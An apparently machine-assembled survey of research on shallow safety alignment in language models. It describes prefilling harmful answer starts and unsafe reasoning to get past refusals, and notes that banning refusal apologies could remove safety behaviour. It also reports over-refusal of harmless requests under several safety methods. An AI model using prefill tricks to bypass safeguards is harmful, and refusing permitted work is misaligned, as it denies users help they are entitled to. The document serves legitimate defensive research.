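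The gain in single-attempt accuracy didn't reduce variety. The share of harder problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by 3.1 points on average. On GSM8K, three other methods of diversifying the attempts improved single-attempt accuracy but scored below ordinary GRPO at 64 attempts.

When the researchers kept ordinary sampling but stopped training on the first token, accuracy was 84.6%, almost the same as with GRPO (84.5%) and below the 86.3% reached with varied first words. Not rewarding the habitual opening isn't enough to produce the gain, so the model must be learning from what it writes after the unusual ones. Even with the first word removed before the comparison, responses divided evenly among the 20 candidate first words varied more in meaning than ordinary samples did.

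If the opening determines which approach a model takes to a problem, a model that always starts the same way practises only one approach. Training can't reinforce a better approach that the model never tries, so a strong preference for "To" may exist mainly because that opening was already common when training began.

Widening the choice of openings works only if the model does reasonably well after its rarer ones. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B solved 97% of GSM8K problems whether it began with its most likely first word or its twentieth most likely, but the base model's accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.1%, nearly tripling its error rate. Drawing from 100 candidates instead of 20 also left one model slightly worse than ordinary GRPO when it had eight attempts.

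### Which fixed openings are worth keeping

Praise seems the safest opening to remove, because steering it up or down barely changed the Qwen3 models' answers. An apology could be useful as a sign that the answer had changed, but most apologetic replies in the disagreement study kept the original claim. In its prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to own its mistakes without apologising excessively.

Disclaimers are different because fixed wording can help readers recognise them quickly and skip them if they already know what they say. The prompt that bans "honestly" also includes instructions to note, on legal and financial questions, that Claude isn't a lawyer or financial adviser, and to keep disclaimers brief. A disclaimer that appears only where it's relevant depends on the request, so it isn't the kind of stock opening that causes problems.

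Removing a stock opening from a model's reasoning can also remove behaviour that readers value. Banning "Okay" in the base model Olmo-3-7B would lower its MATH-500 score by about 20 points if the model started with "To" instead, but might have almost no effect if it started with "Hmm". Fully post-trained models depend much less on the opening word, but measuring accuracy before and after a ban would still be wise.

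The riskiest phrase to ban is probably the apology at the start of a refusal. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B away from its refusal wording, most of its refusals of factual questions disappeared. Banning "I'm sorry" could also remove refusals of harmful requests, particularly in a model whose safety training mostly affected the first few tokens. Paech and colleagues' software can detect refusals and leave them out of its training data, which lowers the risk of training them away by accident. Anyone who removes the apology should count the harmful requests the model then answers as well as the apologies that remain.

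## Training the response to follow the content of the request

A developer can change a model's openings safely only if the rest of the response doesn't depend on them. Several training methods aim to remove that dependence. Some train the model on openings that don't suit the request, some have it assess the request in writing before answering, and some score the finished answer regardless of how it began. All of them can teach the model to refuse too much, so results on harmless requests matter as much as results on harmful ones.

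### Recovering from a bad start

Suppose a model never writes the first token of a harmful answer but always writes the rest once that token is in place. The probability of the full answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks perfectly safe. Qi and colleagues use this extreme case to show that a low probability of harmful answers isn't enough. They want the model to return to a safe response even after a harmful answer has begun.

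Each of their training examples joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Half the time k is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss is

0.2 · average of −log p(r | x, h₁…h_k) + 0.8 · average of −log p(y′ | x′)

The first term trains the model to produce the refusal but not the harmful start. The second trains it on harmless requests x′ and its own earlier answers y′, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

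Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat this training with 256 harmful requests. When the model's response was started with the first 40 tokens of a harmful one, it produced a harmful response 57.0% of the time before the training and 4.5% of the time afterwards. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, later tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training. It refused 12.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 14.0% for the original, so the training had no visible cost there. But the protection faded with distance. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. The original Gemma managed 1.3% at most. (The test looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would miss a model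 that changed course in other words.)

Recovery examples train the model to refuse a harmful request after a helpful opening, but not to help with a harmless request after an opening that refuses it.

Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the opening by limiting how much later training could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. Training Llama to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4% without the limit, but only to 3.2% with it, and the summaries were nearly as good. The limit preserves the safety that the opening already provides, but the rest of the response still depends on the opening just as much.

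### Overriding flawed reasoning

Reasoning models have the same weakness on a larger scale. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, had models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request. A 32-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 72% of the time on its own, but only 35% when it continued from the reasoning of a much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model improved from 14% to 51% when it continued from the larger model's reasoning.

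The training method deliberately starts some responses with bad reasoning. For some harmful requests, the model has to continue from reasoning that is heading towards compliance, and for some harmless ones, from overcautious reasoning that is heading towards refusal. The reward depends only on the request and the final answer. The model is trained only on the tokens it wrote itself, so it doesn't learn to produce the bad starts.

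This changes which habits earn reward. In ordinary training, a model's reasoning usually starts in a direction that suits the request, so a model that just continues its start scores about as well as one that judges the request. If half of all attempts started in the wrong direction, continuing the start would be right only half the time, while judging the request would still be right every time. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples work in a similar way on harmful requests, because the response so far no longer predicts what should come next.

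The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of them math problems. It also includes STAR-1, which trains a model to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policy. The last column is a helpfulness score on harmless requests that sound risky, so a lower score means more over-refusal.

| Model and training | Safe answers | Safe answers after unsafe reasoning | Helpfulness on XSTest |
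|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 57.8% | 45.1% | 90.4 |
| Llama 8B, STAR-1 | 77.0% | 59.4% | 78.4 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 78.0 |
| Llama 8B, flawed reasoning | 99.7% | 98.7% | 91.9 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 68.7% | 49.2% | 96.0 |
| Qwen 14B, STAR-1 | 82.7% | 59.1% | 86.4 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 80.5% | 96.8 |
| Qwen 14B, flawed reasoning | 99.0% | 98.1% | 96.8 |

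Ordinary reinforcement learning made Llama safer but also made it refuse too many harmless requests. Training on flawed reasoning made it safer without this over-refusal. Ordinary reinforcement learning hadn't caused over-refusal in Qwen, but training on flawed reasoning made Qwen, too, much better at abandoning unsafe reasoning. Neither model lost accuracy in mathematics, and Qwen's responses stayed about the same length overall.

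Peng and colleagues also varied the supplied reasoning, and two of the results support the explanation based on reward. When they supplied safe reasoning on harmful requests, the model ended up less safe than with no supplied reasoning. It could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning, without learning to correct itself. When they supplied unsafe reasoning on every harmful request, the model was less safe than when they did so on only some. They think it never learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. A model trained this way could also score well by refusing whenever its reasoning starts out unsafe, again without judging the request. They settled on supplying flawed reasoning half the time.

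A harsher test replaced all of the reasoning with unsafe text, so the model had to answer at once. The Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The final answer evidently follows the request more than the reasoning that precedes it. This is good for safety here, but it also makes the written reasoning a poorer guide to what the model will do.

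### Lowering the probability of the whole unsafe answer

Qi and colleagues and Peng and colleagues put the model in situations that it would rarely reach by itself. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept ordinary DPO pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, and changed the order in which the model saw them. For each request they took the untrained model's own response and compared its meaning with both members of the pair:

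m = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

A pair with a high m is easy because the model already tends toward the preferred response. Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages, gradually adding harder pairs to the pool within each stage. After each stage, they used the trained model as the new reference model.

They measured depth by how much less likely training had made each token of an unsafe response:

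δ(t) = log p_before(y_t) − log p_after(y_t)

Between tokens 20 and 100, the average δ was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. A typical token had therefore become about 27 times (e^3.3) less likely after standard DPO and about 8,100 times (e^9.0) less likely after the staged version.

Models trained with the staged version gave harmful responses 9.9% of the time on three unfamiliar test sets, compared with 23.5% after standard DPO, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Over-refusal on XSTest was at or near zero throughout. The staged version also did better when a response already had a harmful start. Qwen3-8B, for example, went on to give a harmful answer 23.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% after standard DPO.

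"Deeper" may not be the best description, though. The total of δ was about three times as large as with standard DPO over the whole response, and 2.7 times as large between tokens 20 and 100. Training therefore had a stronger effect nearly everywhere, with much the same balance between early and late tokens.

One reason may be that renewing the reference model lets the model move further overall, since the penalty counts only the distance from the last stage. This can't explain all of the benefit, because a version that introduced harder pairs gradually but kept the original reference model achieved 9.7 of the 13.6 points of improvement.

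Kumar and colleagues ran their main tests on models whose safety training had already been removed. The normal releases rarely gave harmful responses, so they had much less room to improve.

### Giving the model a second opening

The method that gives *Any-Depth Alignment* its name does not change the model's weights. Every 100 tokens or so, the software pauses the response, inserts the marker that a chat system places before each assistant turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the response. Otherwise it discards them and resumes the original response.

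Inserting the marker again takes advantage of shallow alignment by returning the model to the point where it is most likely to refuse. The model can also use the part of its answer it has already written, which may show more clearly than the request did that something is wrong.

A version that uses less compute skips the extra writing and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted marker. The classifier distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples, and it did much better at the marker than at the last token of the response. Zhang and colleagues report that this method stopped nearly all harmful answers, even 2,500 tokens in, and almost never stopped harmless ones.

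The paper describes this as unlocking the model's innate safety. But the classifier learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so its accuracy shows that the model contains the information, not that the model would have acted on it. The version that lets the model write is better evidence because it needs no training. It worked well on most models with strong safety training and less well on DeepSeek's. In both versions, the response still follows its opening, and the software catches harmful responses as the model writes them.

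### Assessing the request before answering

Developers can also train the model to examine the request before it commits to anything. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its first reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Add the relevant safety policy to each prompt and have a model reason about the request with the policy in view.
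3. Remove the policy from the prompts, keep the reasoning and answers, and train the model to imitate them. It then has to recall the policy by itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can see the policy.

In earlier methods, developers used safety policies only to label or rank answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI reports that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. The two models are quite different, so the improvement may not all come from the safety training.

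*ShallowDefend* assumes that responses depend on their early tokens and tries to use that dependence. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. During reinforcement learning, a simple rule checks whether the decision matches the known type of the conversation, harmful or harmless. A correct decision receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0. An empty reply also receives 0, because the model could otherwise get the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping.

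The decision line is in effect a new opening. Even before training, forcing the model to write "refuse" led to a safe reply every time. The reply still follows the pattern set by the opening, but the choice of opening now depends on the request. The table shows the effects of the format and the training separately.

| Model | Version | Safe replies | Refusals of harmless XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
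| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With the format | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With the format and training | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | With the format | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | With the format and training | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Training accounted for most of Llama's safety and about half of Qwen's. It also accounted for all of Llama's extra over-refusal. The harmless conversations in the training data came from a general chat collection, and few of them would have sounded dangerous, so the data presumably included few examples of complying with requests like the one about killing a Python process.

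*SAVeR²* also starts with a written assessment, but scores more than the decision. On harmful requests, it adds up four rewards, given when the reasoning assesses the request's safety, when neither the reasoning nor the answer contains anything harmful, when the two agree, and when the answer offers constructive advice. GPT-4o assigns these rewards by following written guidance for each request. The paper calls them verifiable, which is generous because no program can check them as it would a sum.

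Harmless requests have matching rewards. The assessment has to conclude that the request is harmless, and the answer has to agree with the assessment and be useful. The next table shows how much these rewards mattered for a 7-billion-parameter model, and includes three methods that train a model to imitate reasoning about safety.

| Training | Average safety score | Average false refusals |
|---|---|---|
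| None | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| R1-Act | 78.8% | 49.3% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| SAVeR², without harmless requests | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR², with harmless requests | 96.1% | 22.3% |

Adding the harmless requests cut false refusals by more than half and lowered the safety score by about three points. This was the best balance among the methods in the table, but the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as it did before training. A model can evidently assess each request in writing and still judge too cautiously.

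SAVeR² includes a further step to protect general reasoning. At each update, it compares the change that would improve safety, g_s, with the change that would improve mathematics and coding, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r

The remainder no longer harms reasoning, at least for small steps. According to the paper, this effectively eliminates the harm to reasoning. The average over five tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one of the coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

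### Scoring the finished answer

A model that must either comply or refuse cannot give a partial answer to requests that deserve one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced that choice when training GPT-5. The paper begins with two wordings of the same technical question about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's earlier o3 model answered the neutral wording in full but responded to the blunter one with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".

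Their reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness:

reward = h · s

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal is completely safe but scores 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal followed by good general advice might score 0.5 and get a reward of 0.5. A complete answer with dangerous details gets 0, however helpful it is. If the reward depended only on whether the model refused, as it roughly did in earlier training, both refusals would get the same reward.

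The first two responses could begin with the same words. When the reward depends on what comes after "I'm sorry", reinforcement learning can train the later tokens. GPT-5's reply to the neutral fireworks question shows the result. It still opens with "Sorry" and refuses to give specific figures, but then discusses safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings don't depend on the company's definition of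 a safe answer.

In OpenAI's automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts, the new version was safer on requests that could have a good or bad purpose. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its unsafe answers tended to be less serious. On harmless requests, it was slightly more helpful. The graders scored helpfulness only for safe answers, and the two versions didn't always give safe answers to the same requests, so their helpfulness scores aren't perfectly comparable. The result is encouraging but indirect evidence about over-refusal.

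### Giving reasons instead of rules

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and that it tries to explain the rules it keeps. It wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out the rules for itself, and to act well where no rule fits. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses the document to generate training text and to rank responses during training. The constitution also retains some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

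If this training works, Claude's refusals should depend on the harm a request could do and not on its resemblance to requests Claude has learned to refuse. The constitution describes this aim but doesn't include measurements of whether training achieves it. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gives an ethical reason when it refuses, which fits the aim, but a model could learn to repeat stock reasons as easily as stock apologies.

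Kim and Kim found that refusals containing only a reason led to less over-refusal. This gives the idea some independent support, but their models were small, and the result may not hold for Claude. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with the rules and their reasons and once with the rules alone, and compare the two versions on requests the rules don't cover.

### Whether models only learn to refuse more

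Ri and colleagues raise the main objection. They tested nine existing safety methods on four reasoning models and concluded that most of the methods made the models refuse all kinds of requests more often without making them deliberate more.

Three of the methods add text while the model reasons: a short safety reminder at the start, regular prompts to reflect, or reminders at points where the model seems about to decide. The other six change the model's weights. STAR-1, SafeKey and R1-ACT train on written safety reasoning. SafeKey's reasoning builds up to a key sentence of insight, and R1-ACT's includes a step that assesses harm. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe reasoning. STAIR and RAPO optimise preferences between pieces of reasoning, and RAPO favours more safety analysis for riskier requests.

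A method can raise both refusal rates and still improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory has a measure that separates the two:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model refuses both kinds of request equally often, d′ is 0. If it becomes more likely to refuse both kinds without getting better at distinguishing them, d′ stays about the same, assuming its tendency to refuse follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind. The table gives Ri and colleagues' rates for Qwen3-8B and the d′ calculated from them.

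| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| Reminder at the start | 31.8% | 13.5% | 0.63 |
| SafeKey | 43.7% | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| STAR-1 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| R1-ACT | 43.0% | 37.8% | 0.13 |
| STAIR | 46.2% | 45.3% | 0.02 |
| ThinkSafe | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| RAPO | 65.3% | 35.0% | 0.78 |

The objection holds almost exactly for SafeKey, since the model refuses far more requests of every kind and distinguishes between them no better than before. STAR-1, R1-ACT and STAIR made the model worse at telling requests apart, but ThinkSafe, RAPO and the simple reminder made it better. RAPO produced an even larger improvement on Olmo-3-7B-Think, where d′ rose from 0.26 to 0.93.

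These gains weren't reliable. On GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO left the model refusing 67.5% of harmless requests and only 56.0% of harmful ones. STAR-1 lowered both refusal rates on that model, though it had raised both on Qwen. Even where d′ improved, few users would accept a model that refuses a third of the harmless test requests, although many of the ones Ri and colleagues chose sound risky. Their conclusion therefore seems right about practical value, but somewhat too strong about what the models learned.

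To measure deliberation, the researchers again counted swings between refusing and complying. Methods that add text mostly reduced these swings, including those that changed the likely outcome. With the reminder at the start, for example, outcome-changing swings in Phi-4-Reasoning fell from 0.14 to 0.05 per piece of reasoning. None of the training methods consistently increased them. But training on reasoning from other sources made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, without losing many of the outcome-changing swings, so by that measure it may have left the decision a little more open.

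Swings are a narrow measure of deliberation because careful deliberation would produce none when all the considerations favor one side. It matters more to users whether changing the content of the request changes the outcome in the right direction, and d′ comes closer to measuring that.

The test included only two of the methods described earlier in this section, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which appear there only as comparisons. Peng and colleagues have the best reply, because their training rewards the model for changing course, which Ri and colleagues found to be rare. In Peng and colleagues' own comparison, STAR-1 made both models less helpful on XSTest, as expected if the objection is right, while training on flawed reasoning didn't. But XSTest is easier than the test Ri and colleagues used, and the original models already scored 90 or more on it. The main results also cover only one of the mismatched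 cases, unsafe reasoning on a harmful request, and not overcautious reasoning on a harmless one.

*ShallowDefend* and SAVeR² appeared after the objection and mostly support it. Both made models much safer but also multiplied refusals of harmless requests. The staged curriculum avoided that increase on XSTest, but the results from its models don't establish whether reasoning models would also avoid it on harder requests.

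Yuan and colleagues could object to the test, which sorts every answer into refusal or compliance and counts any compliance with a harmful request as a failure. A model trained on safe completions might answer a harmful request with a harmless overview, which the test could mark as unsafe. A fair test of such a model would have graders judge what the answer contains and how dangerous it is, the criteria used in its training.
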